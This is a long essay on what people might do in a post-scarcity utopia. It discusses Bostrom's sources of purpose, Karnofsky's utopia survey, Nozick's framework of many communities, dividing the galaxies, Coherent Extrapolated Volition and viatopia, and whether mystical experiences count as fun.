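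### Five rings of defence

Bostrom answers deep redundancy with what he calls five rings of defence. In *Book Review*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander treats these proposals as replies to people with increasingly strict ideas of what counts as cheating.

Pleasure is the first answer to the fear that an idle life would feel empty. Alexander imagines a walk in the woods at sunrise that combines the joy of a first child's birth with Einstein's excitement at his first glimpse of relativity. Bostrom finds raw pleasure intellectually uninteresting but thinks it might be the single most important thing a utopia could offer.

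Many people would pity a drug user enjoying himself on a filthy mattress because his pleasure isn't about anything. So Bostrom adds texture of experience to pleasure, meaning that people would take pleasure in beauty, in understanding truths or in admiring goodness. They would also have much greater powers of appreciation than anyone has now. With enough of that power, he writes, "a duck's beak can fascinate for weeks".

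The third ring, autotelic activity, gives people something to do instead of only watching. Smith explains in another review that an activity is autotelic if it is stimulating in its own right, whether or not it is useful. Bostrom recommends building sandcastles, watching birds and exchanging witty banter. A machine could identify more birds than a person, but that wouldn't give her the experience of watching them.

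Artificial purpose suits someone who wants to strive for a goal she might fail to reach. A golfer, for example, adopts the goal of getting a ball into 18 holes *using a golf club*. Since the restriction is part of the goal, a machine that drops the ball into each hole doesn't help her reach it. Climbers already choose to climb mountains when a helicopter could carry them up. Bostrom has in effect arrived at Suits's definition of a game.

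The remaining objection is that such goals are arbitrary, because nobody needs the ball to be in the hole. Bostrom answers it with social and cultural entanglement, the ways in which other people and traditions call for a particular person's own effort. If a friend asks the resident to speak at his wedding, a machine's brilliant speech would not satisfy his request, because he wanted her to put some thought into it. Robots that performed a community's rituals would not continue its tradition. If a grandmother hoped that her descendants would remember her, only they can fulfill that hope. Parents may also keep a role that even a perfect artificial parent can't fill. Bostrom told Bi that replacing a parent with an indistinguishable robot would destroy a valuable continuing relationship, even if nobody ever noticed.

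He suspects there are many more reasons of this kind. Present emergencies hide them as the sun hides the stars, and people could learn to see these reasons once they had dealt with the emergencies. He may be right, but people can't plan a century around reasons they haven't noticed yet.

### Purpose made to order

Bostrom illustrates the fifth ring with an example he admits is a bit hokey. In Alexander's version, one person (call her Anna) pledges to be sad unless another, Ben, climbs Everest. If willpower isn't enough, she has her brain altered to make sure she keeps the pledge. Ben cares about Anna, and he can't send a machine in his place because she wants him to climb it himself. He now has something to do that matters to someone else. Anna benefits too, since she has made a difference by giving Ben a purpose.

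Ben's purpose is partly real, because Anna really would be sad if he failed, and the climb would prevent that. But suppose her mood is 90 out of 100 before the pledge and would drop to 60 if he failed, and that he has an 80% chance of reaching the top. The pledge lowers her expected mood from 90 to 84, and even if he succeeds, her mood ends up no higher than before. So the pledge can be worthwhile only if having a purpose is valuable enough to make up for the risk. The two purposes also have little content beyond each other, since Anna's is to give Ben something to do and Ben's is to prevent a harm that she arranged for him to prevent.

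People can sometimes create a real purpose deliberately. Some couples have a baby partly because they want someone to look after, and the baby's hunger is still real. But a baby can't decide to stop being hungry, whereas Anna could have the alteration reversed. Ben might do her more good by talking her out of the pledge than by climbing. If she has made reversal impossible, he has good reason to be annoyed with her, but he does have a need to meet.

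The wedding speech avoids this awkwardness. The groom wants to hear from his friend because he values her, and he would want it however busy she was. Alexander's more natural example is a World Cup player whose community cares about the result. The fans also didn't start caring in order to keep the players occupied. Purposes of this kind seem as real in utopia as they are now, but there may not be enough of them. Few people give more than a handful of wedding speeches, and Chace reports that even parenting would take up too little of a very long life to provide its purpose.

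### Would sport survive?

Artificial purpose relies heavily on games, and Alexander doubts that sport would survive if people understood it completely. Success at weightlifting depends on biology and training, and the sport is exciting partly because people don't fully understand either. If a computer could use lifters' genes and training plans to calculate exactly what they would lift in a year's time, only a few people with the best genes would compete, and one of them might lose because he missed a session for his mother's funeral. Team sports would keep a little uncertainty, since a gust of wind can move a ball, but perhaps no more than betting models leave now.

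Redesigned bodies would make things worse. If players had robot bodies, the richest could buy the best one and win. Officials could try to ban unfair advantages, but once people choose every feature of a body, it is hard to say which advantages are unfair. Alexander expects most "talent" would be skill at exploiting the definitions of an unfair advantage.

Perfect prediction would remove the suspense but not the difficulty, which is what Hurka values. If the computer predicts that the resident will lift 100 kilograms after a year of training, she still has to do the training. Players could also ban forecasts, as they ban other shortcuts, and some sailing classes already require nearly identical boats. Alexander's objection is strong against a future Olympics, which would need intrusive policing and constant argument, but much weaker against a group of friends who trust one another.

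He has a similar doubt about religion, which Bostrom also counts as a source of purpose. If superintelligent people worked out which religion was true and what each act of worship achieved, going to church might feel like an administrative chore.

His favourite idea is one that Bostrom mentions only in passing, which is to have zones without utopia, where no machine comes to the rescue. A climber who fell into a crevasse there could die, so the danger would be real. But she might lie at the bottom shouting that she had changed her mind. Somebody would have to decide beforehand whether to allow zones where she would not be rescued even then.

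### A list without a ranking

Several reviewers complain that Bostrom collects answers without choosing among them. The economist Robin Hanson, on his blog Overcoming Bias, quotes one who calls the book "more of a survey of all possible answers". Chace calls it a "huge swerve" that Bostrom looks for the meaning of life and then doesn't provide it. A fictional dean cuts short the book's final lecture, which spares Bostrom from giving a definite answer.

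Matthew Hammerton's review of Bostrom makes the complaint more precise. Bostrom suggests that immense pleasure and beauty might compensate for a shortage of meaning, but he doesn't explain how much each kind of good counts, so we can't tell whether they would. He also discusses the philosopher Thaddeus Metz's theory that a meaningful life must produce something of value, a condition few utopians could meet. Bostrom proposes a rival theory, on which people can find meaning by loving and appreciating the good around them, but Hammerton notes that he doesn't systematically defend it against the alternatives. One alternative is Wolf's account, on which appreciation is not enough.

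Bostrom told Clearer Thinking that he wanted to prepare whoever eventually has to decide what the future is for, so he can fairly say that he never meant to argue for a thesis. But those people would have to divide resources between golf courses and bliss, and they would need more than a list to do that.

Hanson also thinks the list reflects the values of Western academics like Bostrom. It has little to offer someone who wants honour, conquest or a great many descendants. A second *Book Review*, on the Bayesian Investor blog, calls it strange that Bostrom barely mentions the Eastern cultures that discourage attachment to purpose, since they suggest people could stop needing purpose. Wolf might worry that this would repeat what the gods did to Sisyphus. But a monk who gives up striving after years of reflection hasn't necessarily deluded himself or dulled his mind, so her objection doesn't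 clearly apply to him.

### Danaher's choice

The Irish philosopher John Danaher defends a future without work in *Automation and Utopia* (2019), the subject of Mindscape's *John Danaher on Our Coming Automated Utopia*. He compares two forms it might take. In a cyborg utopia, people merge with technology so that they can keep up with machines and stay useful. In a virtual utopia, people leave useful tasks to the machines and devote themselves to games and other pursuits whose stakes they set themselves. Danaher prefers the virtual utopia, partly because upgraded people might remain stuck in the competitive working life he wants them to escape.

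"Virtual" here covers chess clubs as well as computer simulations, and the skill, friendship and disappointment that people find in either are real. Danaher draws on Suits for the claim that games could occupy people well, and on Nozick for the idea that people could move among many worlds until they found one that suited them. Further improvement in machines can't undermine his proposal, because it never depended on people being useful. But it doesn't restore the good that Hurka finds missing from utopian medicine.

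Overseeing the machines might remain a useful job. *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* (2026) argues that people who delegate most of their work still need to be able to set goals, to give and test reasons, and to refuse or revise what a system produces. Without these abilities, they have abdicated the work rather than delegated it. The paper recommends that institutions give people regular occasions to practise them. Alexander similarly suggests politics as a source of purpose, since even utopians would have to settle questions like the one about the climber in the crevasse. Such work is more than a game as long as people's decisions affect what happens, but it could become merely ceremonial if the machines would always decide better, even by people's own standards.

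### Something to do for a century

On this view the resident should build the boat, and it is a good sign if she cares how it turns out. She would do well to pick projects with many different parts and to love what she works on. She might sew her daughter's costumes, speak at her friends' weddings and sail in a race that her town has held every June for eighty years. Bostrom suggests that people with very long lives might save some mysteries for later, so she could leave a few questions about the sea unanswered until she was ninety.

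If someone in a world without scarcity spent a century solving sudoku, Suits would not object. Wolf would grant that she felt fulfilled but would not call her life meaningful, and Hurka's judgment would depend on how hard the puzzles were. Whatever she did with her time, she would probably never save a stranger from drowning, because a machine would reach the stranger first. Hurka would count that as a loss to her, even though the stranger is better off being rescued by the machine.

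## Leaving the choice to people and to later reflection

The sudoku solver could reply that how she spends her century is her own business. Many people would agree, including some who share Wolf's low opinion of sudoku, because they think nobody should decide now what everyone's future is for. Some want to give people resources and freedom and let them form communities they like. Others want society to set up a process for finding out what is best and act on the answer later. These aims can conflict, since free people may choose badly, and a careful process may recommend something that hardly anyone now wants.

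### Why one utopia won't suit everyone

In *Why Describing Utopia Goes Badly*, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, explains why detailed descriptions of utopia tend to put readers off. Such descriptions sound dull because they leave out conflict, although people often become close by struggling together or joking at someone's expense. They sound homogeneous because a vivid description has to pick particular activities, and any one way of life appeals to few people. They also sound alien because people value many things about their present lives that they couldn't easily name, and readers sense that something is missing.

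One of Karnofsky's examples is *Walden Two*, B. F. Skinner's novel about a community whose members work four hours a day and spend much of the rest on art, chess and tennis. Most sentences in a plot summary describe improvements when read individually, but Karnofsky pictures fake smiles and half-hearted tennis. By the time he learns that members may not thank one another, he is thinking of *Brave New World*. He attributes this reaction to the difficulty of describing a much better world, and doesn't conclude that such a world is impossible. An accurate description of the present might have horrified most people a thousand years ago.

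Karnofsky also asked several hundred people, recruited online, to rate descriptions of utopias on a five-point scale. He used the most appealing ones he could find in existing writings and added some of his own. None averaged as high as 4. In the highest-rated one, people could do whatever they wanted as long as they didn't interfere with anyone else's life. They could buy or sell anything and choose their daily activities and their children's education, and technology had made everyone rich enough to afford what they wanted. This result surprised Karnofsky, because the respondents were overwhelmingly on the political left. A utopia he had written around government scored very badly. Single features scored much higher than whole worlds. "No one goes hungry" scored at least 4.5, and so did the absence of violent conflict and of discrimination by race or gender.

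The survey is decent evidence that people agree more readily on which evils to remove than on what to put in their place. It is weaker evidence that they prize freedom, because the winning description also included strong friendships and a world where "everyone feels happy, wealthy, and fulfilled". To separate the two, a survey would have to keep happiness the same in every description and vary only the freedom. Averages also hide disagreement. A description averages 3.5 if everyone is lukewarm about it, but also if half the respondents rate it 5 and half rate it 2, in which case the world it describes would suit half of them very well. Respondents were also rating a paragraph, and their ratings may be a poor guide to how they would feel after living in that world for ten years.

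### Many communities under one framework

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the American philosopher Robert Nozick doubted that any one kind of life could be best for people as different as Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor, Yogi Berra and Moses. So he proposed a political framework within which people could try out many utopias.

He began with a thought experiment in which anyone can design a world and fill it with people, who are then free to stay or to design another world and move there. If the resident designs a world in which she is empress and takes everyone's boats, her subjects will design the same world without an empress and move there. A world is stable only if nobody in it would rather be in another world they could design. To keep other people's company, she has to be worth having around, so stable worlds tend to be ones in which everyone gains from everyone else's presence.

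Actual people can found communities, though they can't design worlds. In Nozick's framework, a minimal state protects individual rights and enforces contracts, and people may form any community that others will freely join. A community can be as strict as a monastery if its members may leave. Today, leaving often means giving up a house, a job and one's friends. Without scarcity, losing the house and the job would no longer be a problem, so the framework should work better, though friends would still be hard to replace.

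In a 2014 blog post, Scott Alexander imagined something similar, an archipelago where any group with its own idea of how to live can settle an island. A central government stops the islands from attacking or polluting one another, and makes sure that children learn about the other islands and can leave. Without those lessons, someone brought up to fear outsiders may never think of using their right to leave. But requiring the lessons keeps the framework from being fully neutral, because a community can't choose to raise its children knowing no other life.

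Karnofsky, in *Visualizing Utopia*, replaces the islands with doors. Everyone starts in a waiting room with four of them:

1. The first leads to today's world without such things as disease, hunger, violence and racism.
2. The second leads to constant pleasure, or to constant equanimity.
3. The third leads to a world of extraordinary art, games and science, in which people still compete, envy each other and fail.
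4. The fourth leads to much the same world as the third, but its people are calmer and kinder.

In the third world, a "song" might begin with fifty years of a simulated life, including a long marriage that slowly falls apart. Just after the divorce, the listener wanders into a bar where a band is playing exactly the right tune.

People in a waiting room choose a door to one of several worlds, along with a rule for reconsidering that choice. One person might keep a pass code that brings her back to the waiting room at any time. Another might choose to forget that the room exists and return to it after ten years. Anyone can add a door. Karnofsky finds this arrangement fairly satisfying, though none of the four worlds would satisfy him by itself.

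The second rule partly answers the fun theorists' complaint that a challenge feels less real when people can always escape it. But someone who has forgotten that she can leave can't do so if she is miserable in the second year.

### Dividing the galaxies

Someone who wants as much bliss as possible will want nearly all the matter there is, while most people could have everything they hope for in one galaxy. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that the majority could turn the Milky Way into a common-sense utopia and a utilitarian minority could take the other galaxies within reach. This division is a much larger version of Pearce's island in an ocean of hedonium, and both groups would think the result nearly as good as possible.

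Cleo Nardo's *Stratified Utopia* (2025) develops the idea in ten levels. Near Earth, people drive to school and go to parties in a world much like ours but without its atrocities. In levels farther out, they live for centuries, and beyond that they change their bodies and eventually live in simulations. The most distant galaxies might contain no people at all, only matter arranged to be as valuable as possible by some exotic standard.

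A simple example shows why both sides might agree. Suppose the side with ordinary values cares a hundred times as much about nearby resources as about distant ones, and the side with exotic values has the opposite preference. If each side gets half of everything, each scores 50.5 out of a possible 101. If the ordinary side takes everything nearby and the exotic side takes everything far away, each scores 100.

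Nardo gives this future a probability of only about 5%, which is the product of rough guesses for four conditions: that resources go to whoever values them most (75%), that both kinds of value have comparable influence when the division is made (50%), that they still want different things by then (45%), and that the division lasts (30%).

The third condition is the most worrying. Groups that care about the same thing in incompatible ways have little to trade. Moorhouse and MacAskill give the example of two people who both think worship is what matters but worship different gods. Hedonists and objective list theorists might do better, because they could agree to create beings who are both blissful and wise. But the beings that produce the most bliss per unit of energy are unlikely to be the wisest, so a strict maximiser on either side would still give something up.

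Some people also object to what happens in other people's territory. A reader of *Stratified Utopia* described one person who thinks wild nature is full of suffering and another who thinks living in an AI-managed environment would be torture. Nardo answers that people with the first concern usually care about suffering everywhere, so they would mostly want the distant galaxies. This is plausible for some of them, but Nardo has no answer for someone who cares only about suffering on Earth, and concedes that contested holy sites are also a problem. Bargaining also invites threats. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, she can threaten to mistreat many of them unless he gives her what she wants.

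Free people may also neglect something they all value. MacAskill gave an example in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours. Suppose a million people care mostly about themselves and slightly about some shared good. If one of them gives a dollar, the good gains only a dollar, and she would rather have spent it on herself. If they all agree to give a dollar, each gets a million dollars' worth of the good for one dollar, so they may all vote for a tax that none of them would pay voluntarily. But each is still better off if the others pay and she doesn't. If people could edit their minds, she could even remove her concern for the good before the negotiations began. MacAskill thinks this is a reason for having a government that can make contributions binding, which goes beyond Nozick's minimal state.

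### What people would want if they knew more

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, proposes a way for a superintelligent AI system to find out what people want beneath their mistakes. He starts with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it. It is in box B. There is a sense in which Fred wants box B, and Yudkowsky calls what he wants in this sense his volition. To extrapolate it is to work out what he would choose if he were different in certain ways. The AI system would imagine four changes:

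1. People know more. Fred learns where the diamond is and asks for box B.
2. They think faster. Someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks would, after another week's thought, see a much simpler way.
3. They are more like the people they wish they were. Suppose that Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow his own. The wish to kill Steve drops out.
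4. They have "grown up farther together". The AI system models people influencing one another, since nobody forms their values alone in a padded cell.

The system then looks for wishes that cohere, meaning that many people's extrapolated selves share them and few strongly oppose them. This isn't a majority vote, since a strong, clear wish held by 10% of people can outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60%. Where the extrapolated wishes conflict, or where the system can't predict them, it leaves the matter open. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later explanation of the proposal, gives the example of a system that protects people from extermination but doesn't interfere with their choice of pizza toppings.

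People's wishes about the procedure also count, so it can rewrite or replace itself. Yudkowsky therefore presents it as a starting point, which humanity might use to choose a constitution or some other arrangement. He wanted to avoid a mistake the ancient Greeks might have made. According to Arbital, they would have told a superintelligence to provide glorious deaths in battle. They would have done better to ask it what they would want after learning and thinking more, and people today may be just as mistaken.

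### A good place to decide from

MacAskill would leave more of the thinking to actual people. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), he defines viatopia as a stage from which a society is well placed to reach a nearly ideal future, even if nobody can yet describe that future. Lost hikers may not know which way to go, but they know it helps to climb to higher ground and look around. A society could likewise secure things useful for almost any aim, such as material abundance, scientific knowledge, peace and a very low risk of catastrophe. It would also keep many futures possible, encourage people to reflect on their values, and arrange public debate so that better arguments tend to win.

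MacAskill contrasts viatopia, which means getting ready to choose well, with utopianism, which picks a destination now, and protopianism, which fixes the most urgent problems one at a time. Utopians have a bad record, and protopians have trouble when large problems arrive together. For example, a society might have to choose between speeding up AI to cure diseases sooner and slowing down to become wiser and safer first. MacAskill thinks protopians might favour the quick gains at the expense of the long run. But getting ready to choose well doesn't settle the question either, since the people who would die of those diseases also have a strong claim. He calls his list provisional, and so far viatopia is more a way of setting priorities than a plan.

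Both proposals look most attractive if reflection would lead people to the same values. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that it would. Present agreement on ethics may only mean that people have hardly begun to reflect, just as two people who walk in different directions from the same spot are still close after ten metres but could be very far apart after a hundred miles. Two people who both became classical utilitarians would still have to agree on which experiences are best and which physical systems produce them most efficiently. If there are objective moral truths, people might come to believe them without wanting to act on them, and if there are none, it is hard to see why everyone should reach the same values.

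But universal agreement may not be necessary. If only a minority reach the right view, they could bargain for a share of the galaxies and use it well. The reflective approach would then depend on the liberal one for that minority's share.

### The values in the procedure

Yudkowsky admits that handing decisions to humanity "is still a decision". Someone must first choose whose wishes to extrapolate. The proposal on Arbital is to use those of everyone now alive, which leaves out animals and the dead. If people who had thought harder would want animals to count, the procedure will then include them, whereas including them from the start might build in an error.

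But the programmers could use the same argument to justify extrapolating only themselves. If they ought to include everyone else, their extrapolated selves will presumably say so. Arbital replies that leaving out living people would be unfair and would give them a reason to fight over the system. That is a good reply, but it relies on fairness, which is itself a value, and it leaves open how much weight each person should get. A commenter on the page lists several alternatives, including weight according to present influence and equal weight for all humans who have ever lived, and doubts that any is the obvious choice.

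Arbital also considers what to do if 90% of people, even after ideal reflection, would cheerfully own and hurt artificial beings. It suggests using the extrapolated wishes of the project's contributors as a veto on the result. The system would then try again, leaving out the parts of people's volitions that would ignore everyone else if given unchecked power. This is a decent moral test for which wishes count, but it means the procedure is no longer neutral.

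Defenders can give up the claim of neutrality and say that people who disagree about the answer may still agree on how to look for it. Arbital compares them to two physicists who disagree about the mass of the electron but trust the same experiments. But the electron has a mass whatever the physicists think. If there is no moral truth for reflection to find, the answer may depend on who reflects and how, and then people whose views lose out have less reason to accept it.

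People may also reject a good future when they see it. Yudkowsky expects that something about even a very good future would horrify people now, much as America in 2000 would have horrified many Americans in 1800. He considers appointing a "Last Judge", who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. Such a judge might veto real moral progress, but without one, a failure in the procedure might go unnoticed.

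### Experiences nobody would think to choose

Even when people choose freely, they can only choose among things they have heard of, and they tend to prefer those they can imagine. If the best experiences are as strange as Carlsmith suspects, people might never choose them. Moorhouse and MacAskill add that some might be so alien that nobody could have them and remain the same person, just as a bat couldn't learn what it is like to be human without ceasing to be a bat. People pursuing their own good would then have no reason to seek such experiences, however valuable they were.

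Karnofsky's waiting room helps with experiences that people can try and then leave. He also expects actual societies to change gradually, with some people going first and others deciding whether to follow. Neither the waiting room nor gradual change helps much with an experience that permanently changes people, because they can't go back and compare.

Extrapolation looks better suited to the problem, since the AI system could try to work out what the resident would choose if she knew what every experience was like. But a version of her who knew that might be incomprehensible to her. Yudkowsky gives the example of distant future selves who are 80% likely to attach a huge value to cheesecake, for reasons nobody today can follow. He thinks this would be a good reason to stop people from destroying cheesecakes, but not to make people fill their lives with cheesecake. So he suggests that it should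 be easy for distant selves to say "stop" and hard for them to say "do this". This rule would protect people from bizarre instructions, but if the best experiences are beyond their present understanding, it would also often block the advice they most need.

### Choices that can't be undone

Yudkowsky objects to starting with individual freedom because it is a "one-way hatch". A society that decides things together can later decide to give everyone a private world, but once it has done so, people can't easily decide together to go back. For example, if the AI system gave each infant whatever that infant's own volition called for, some might never grow up in any way we would recognise, because parents, not infants, want infants to become adults. A liberal has a good answer in the case of adults, which is that collective decisions go wrong too and the right to leave lets people escape them.

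Dividing the galaxies carries a similar risk. Nardo's arrangement has to last, but people near Earth might learn more over a million years and regret having traded away nearly everything else. Putting off the division would avoid this, and a century's delay is a small loss to a civilisation that could last billions of years.

Somebody would have to enforce the delay, though, because any group that sent out probes early could claim galaxies while the rest were still thinking. MacAskill wants institutions that keep many futures possible and that nobody can easily overturn. If such institutions were badly designed, they might be hard to correct. A few lasting rules about war, exit and open debate seem better than a lasting decision about what to use the galaxies for, but even those rules could be wrong.

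### Ten years behind each door

Karnofsky imagines people living roughly five centuries, long enough for about two tries of sixty or seventy years behind each of his four doors. The resident has only one century, so she could spend ten years behind each door and the remaining sixty behind whichever she liked best. She might build boats in the third world and decide that the fourth was too calm for her. If she preferred bowling and sudoku, nobody would tell her she was wasting her time. Someone in constant bliss may never want to recite a pass code to get out, so she would have to decide in advance how to leave the second world.

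She would also have some say in larger questions, such as whether digital minds should vote, and could spend as much or as little time on them as she liked. In a viatopia, distant galaxies would probably stay empty for her whole life, because people would still be discussing what to do with them.

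## Do sublime and mystical experiences count as fun?

People might spend a century discussing what to do with the distant galaxies, agree to fill them with fun, and then discover that they meant different things by the word. Malwida von Meysenbug, who knelt by the ocean and felt at one with everything, would probably not have said that she was having fun, but a future without such moments might still be worse. How people use the word determines whether they call an experience fun, but not whether a good future should contain it, which depends on what is valuable. Fun theory uses the word so broadly that these two questions are easy to confuse.

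### What people call fun

Psychologists have done little research on fun. For *A Liberating-Engagement Theory of Consumer Fun* (2021), Oh and Pham, two marketing researchers, interviewed 21 people in New York and Las Vegas and collected written accounts from 145 more, mostly about a recent time when they "really had fun". People repeatedly described being absorbed in something they did purely to enjoy it and feeling free of something that usually held them back, such as work, children or a diet. One woman whose children were away spent the weekend in her pyjamas, watching television and eating their Easter sweets. Oh and Pham think fun needs both absorption and release. A symphony can absorb a listener, and good news from a doctor can be a release, but neither is usually fun. Novelty, company, spontaneity and clear limits in time and place make fun more likely.

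They then tested the idea on new groups. When 188 people rated a recent experience that had interested them, a model based on absorption and release accounted for 67% of the variation in how fun it was. In another study, 296 people described either a fun experience or a happy one. The fun experiences scored higher for release (6.22 against 5.86 out of 7) and lower for meaning (6.10 against 6.35). When absorption and release were equal, more meaningful experiences tended to be less fun. Coders also compared 541 photographs people had submitted of fun or happy moments. The fun photographs showed more silly faces, and fewer of them showed something that looked significant to the person (5% against 12%).

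The difference in meaning is small, and even the fun experiences averaged above 6 out of 7, so an experience can be both meaningful and fun. But the results help explain why few people would call a mystical experience fun, even though it is absorbing and offers a much greater release than a break from childcare. Sanderson quotes Christopher Hamilton's description of that release as freedom from "the burdens of individuality". Oh and Pham similarly observe that Samuel Barber's *Adagio for Strings* can absorb and fulfil a listener without being fun. Fun seems to require lightness as well as absorption and release. Some ecstatic experiences, such as singing along at a concert, have that lightness and are clearly fun.

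The need for release may make fun harder to have in a world without scarcity. Oh and Pham trace the modern idea of fun to factory work and compulsory schooling, which made people want a break, and the resident has no job or debts to take a break from. But hardship can also rule out fun. A woman in her forties who had been homeless since she was twelve told the researchers that she last had fun when she was ten. The resident may do best with a few restrictions she chooses herself, such as a strict training schedule, so that she can enjoy a Saturday off.

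### Fun afterwards, and not even then

Climbers sort experiences into three types of fun. Type I is fun while it happens, like skiing in powder snow. Type II is miserable at the time but fun in retrospect, and Type III is never fun at all. In REI's *The Fun Scale*, the climber Kelly Cordes recalls learning the scale from a friend in Alaska in 2001. A week earlier, Cordes and a partner had climbed Mount Huntington, where the last thousand feet of steep snow kept collapsing under them and they could find nothing to anchor a rope to. On the summit the partner said that he wanted his mother, but by the time they got back to town he was asking what they should try next year.

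Grierson (2021), in *The Mystery of “Type 2 Fun”*, collects some explanations for why people remember miserable experiences as fun. The economist George Loewenstein found that within ten or twenty seconds of finishing a punishing uphill run, he could no longer remember how bad it had felt. People also tend to remember past events as better than they were, and a disaster makes a good story to share. If these explanations are right, people who say that a climb was fun are partly mistaken about what it was like. They may still be right to be glad they did it, since they did gain friendship and a story.

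DRMacIver's *Types of enjoyment* calls Type II fun a confused idea because it treats anything people enjoyed and want to repeat as fun. A hard Thai massage hurts in a satisfying way. Some word games make players groan with real irritation, but they play again. People sob over sad novels. People seek out these experiences, though none of them is fun, either at the time or later.

A terrifying mystical experience may look like the climbers' Type II fun. In *Survey study of challenging experiences after ingesting psilocybin mushrooms*, Carbonaro, Bradstreet and colleagues asked 1,993 people about their worst experience with the drug, and 39% ranked it among the five most challenging experiences of their lives. According to *Psychedelic Harm Reduction and Integration*, 84% of the people in that survey nevertheless reported good long-term outcomes. But saying that an experience was beneficial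 is different from saying that it was fun. In ordinary English, then, only a few mystical experiences are fun, though people can want the others too.

### A game of chess and an hour by the sea

Suppose the resident plays a close game of chess in the morning and has an experience like von Meysenbug's in the evening. Both absorb her completely and distort her sense of time. Psychologists call the absorption she feels in chess "flow". *The consciousness state space (CSS)* explains that people in flow face challenges they have a chance of meeting, with clear goals and immediate feedback. The website Pursuit of Happiness includes a sense of control among the features of flow. In the chess game, the resident chooses each of her moves and soon finds out whether it was good.

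By the sea, she has no moves to choose. She may have needed skill to reach this state, perhaps from years of meditation, but once the experience begins, trying harder doesn't help. James described this passivity, and *From the attenuation of self-boundaries to inner peace* found that people who put themselves into a trance similarly felt less like the agents of their own thoughts.

People say they forget themselves in both flow and mystical experiences, but they forget different things. Parvizi-Wayne, Sandved-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Forgetting ourselves in flow*, argue that flow removes a person's awareness of herself as an object, someone with a past and a future whom she can think about. The task leaves her no attention for imagining next week, but she keeps a bodily awareness of being the one who acts. While playing chess, the resident may forget that she is seventy but still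 know that it is her move. In a deep mystical state, she might lose even the awareness that she is acting. One volunteer in *Psychedelics align brain activity with context*, a brain-imaging study of psilocybin, lost track of who and where they were, and of whether they were there at all.

Beautiful Minds' *Reclaiming Flow*, however, treats flow and what the psychologist Abraham Maslow called peak experiences as the same experience. In a peak experience, the person and the world briefly fuse, and in flow, action and awareness merge. But the chess player merges with her own activity, whereas von Meysenbug merged with an ocean she wasn't acting on. Beers (2023), in *Peak experiences*, also separates the two, because peak experiences often bring a sense of significance and spirituality.

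Each game of chess brings new positions, and what the resident learns in one game helps her in the next. Her first mystical experience may be stranger than anything in chess, but the tenth might not teach her much that the first did not, since people's accounts of these states are so similar.

Fear also works differently in games and in mystical experiences. A chess player may dread losing, but this adds to the fun because a loss has no consequences outside the game. Mystical experiences can come with real terror. *Psilocybin occasioned mystical-type experiences*, which tested several doses of the drug, found that 39% of volunteers had extreme anxiety or fear at the two highest doses, and 72% had a mystical-type experience. Those figures add up to 111%, so at least a tenth of the volunteers had both, though perhaps in different sessions. People enjoy being frightened on a roller coaster partly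 because they know when the ride will end. Someone who is no longer sure that she exists can hardly remind herself that the experience will end. She can't easily be playful about it either, because it is likely to seem more important than anything else in her life.

After the chess game, the resident is a slightly better player and perhaps closer to her opponent. A mystical experience can have larger effects, both good and bad. McCulloch, Grzywacz and colleagues (2022), in *Psilocybin-Induced Mystical-Type Experiences are Related to Persisting Positive Effects*, gave psilocybin to 28 healthy volunteers and found that stronger mystical experiences were associated with lasting benefits. In *Characterization and prediction of acute and sustained response to psychedelic psilocybin*, a study of a meditation retreat, people who lost more of their sense of ego boundaries reported greater changes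 in attitudes and behaviour four months later. Robinson, Luke and colleagues (2026), in *Extended difficulties after psychedelic experiences*, surveyed 6,476 users of psychedelics and found that the most common lasting difficulties were existential struggle, depression and a sense that the world is unreal. All of this evidence comes from drug experiences, so it is only a rough guide to those that happen in prayer or on a beach.

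### Held against fun theory's requirements

*31 Laws of Fun* gives advice about whole lives and does not discuss mystical experience. A single such experience does unevenly against its main requirements:

| Requirement | Does a mystical experience meet it? |
|---|---|
| Novelty that teaches something | At first, if it teaches anything true; less clearly with repetition |
| Pleasant surprises | Often, though the surprise may be terrifying |
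| Caring about something outside oneself | Usually |
| Lasting consequences | For many people |
| Full use of the body and senses | Sometimes, but in some states all sensation falls away |
| Hard challenges | No |
| Living by one's own strength | Not while it lasts; partly, if years of practice led to it |
| Complicated dealings with other people | Rarely |
| Freedom from vastly superior beings | No, if it seems to be an experience of God |

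The last failure is the most fundamental. Yudkowsky wants to keep people from living in the shadow of gods, but Gregory of Nyssa's Moses wants above all to follow behind God. If planners kept every superior being out of people's way to protect the boat-builder, they would disappoint the mystic.

The list also includes a warning against filling a utopia with things people think they *should* enjoy, such as singing hymns in heaven. A reader who had studied at a Bible college objected that the Bible never describes heaven as endless hymn-singing. The warning is still useful because some people who report bliss in prayer may only think they ought to feel it, and planners would need a way to tell who does feel it.

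Most of the failures concern what happens during the experience. Laughing at a joke or watching a sunset fails many of the same tests, and the resident could meet nearly all the requirements in the rest of her week. Yudkowsky also ends the list by saying that he does not deny whatever it leaves out. He happened not to write about humour, for example, though he says a world without laughter would be a sad one. So a life designed by fun theorists can include mystical experience. But the list gives them little help in deciding how much to include, because most of its requirements are about what people do and become, and the mystic values something that happens to her.

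### Three ways to plan for them

Sublime and mystical experiences could count as fun in a broad sense. Fun theory already includes love and beauty, so it could easily include awe. But the more broadly fun is defined, the less useful the word is to planners. If it covers everything that makes life worth living, an instruction to fill the future with fun gives no guidance about what to include. Planners would then rely on the list of requirements, or on whatever the word "fun" brought to mind. They would probably keep the ecstasies that resemble games, such as dancing all night, and leave out silent prayer and the terror that Burke found in the sublime.

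Other people would say that these experiences are valuable without being fun, so "fun" is the wrong name for what a good future should provide. This fits ordinary English, and it fits the massage, the sad novel and *King Lear*. Yudkowsky could answer that only the label has changed. That is fair if everyone knows what the label covers, but someone who hears only "fun" may picture a party. The view that these experiences aren't fun has a gap too, since it doesn't explain what makes an experience worth having when it isn't fun. Without an explanation, people might treat solemnity as a sign of value, and planners might then neglect the kind of silliness shown in Oh and Pham's photographs.

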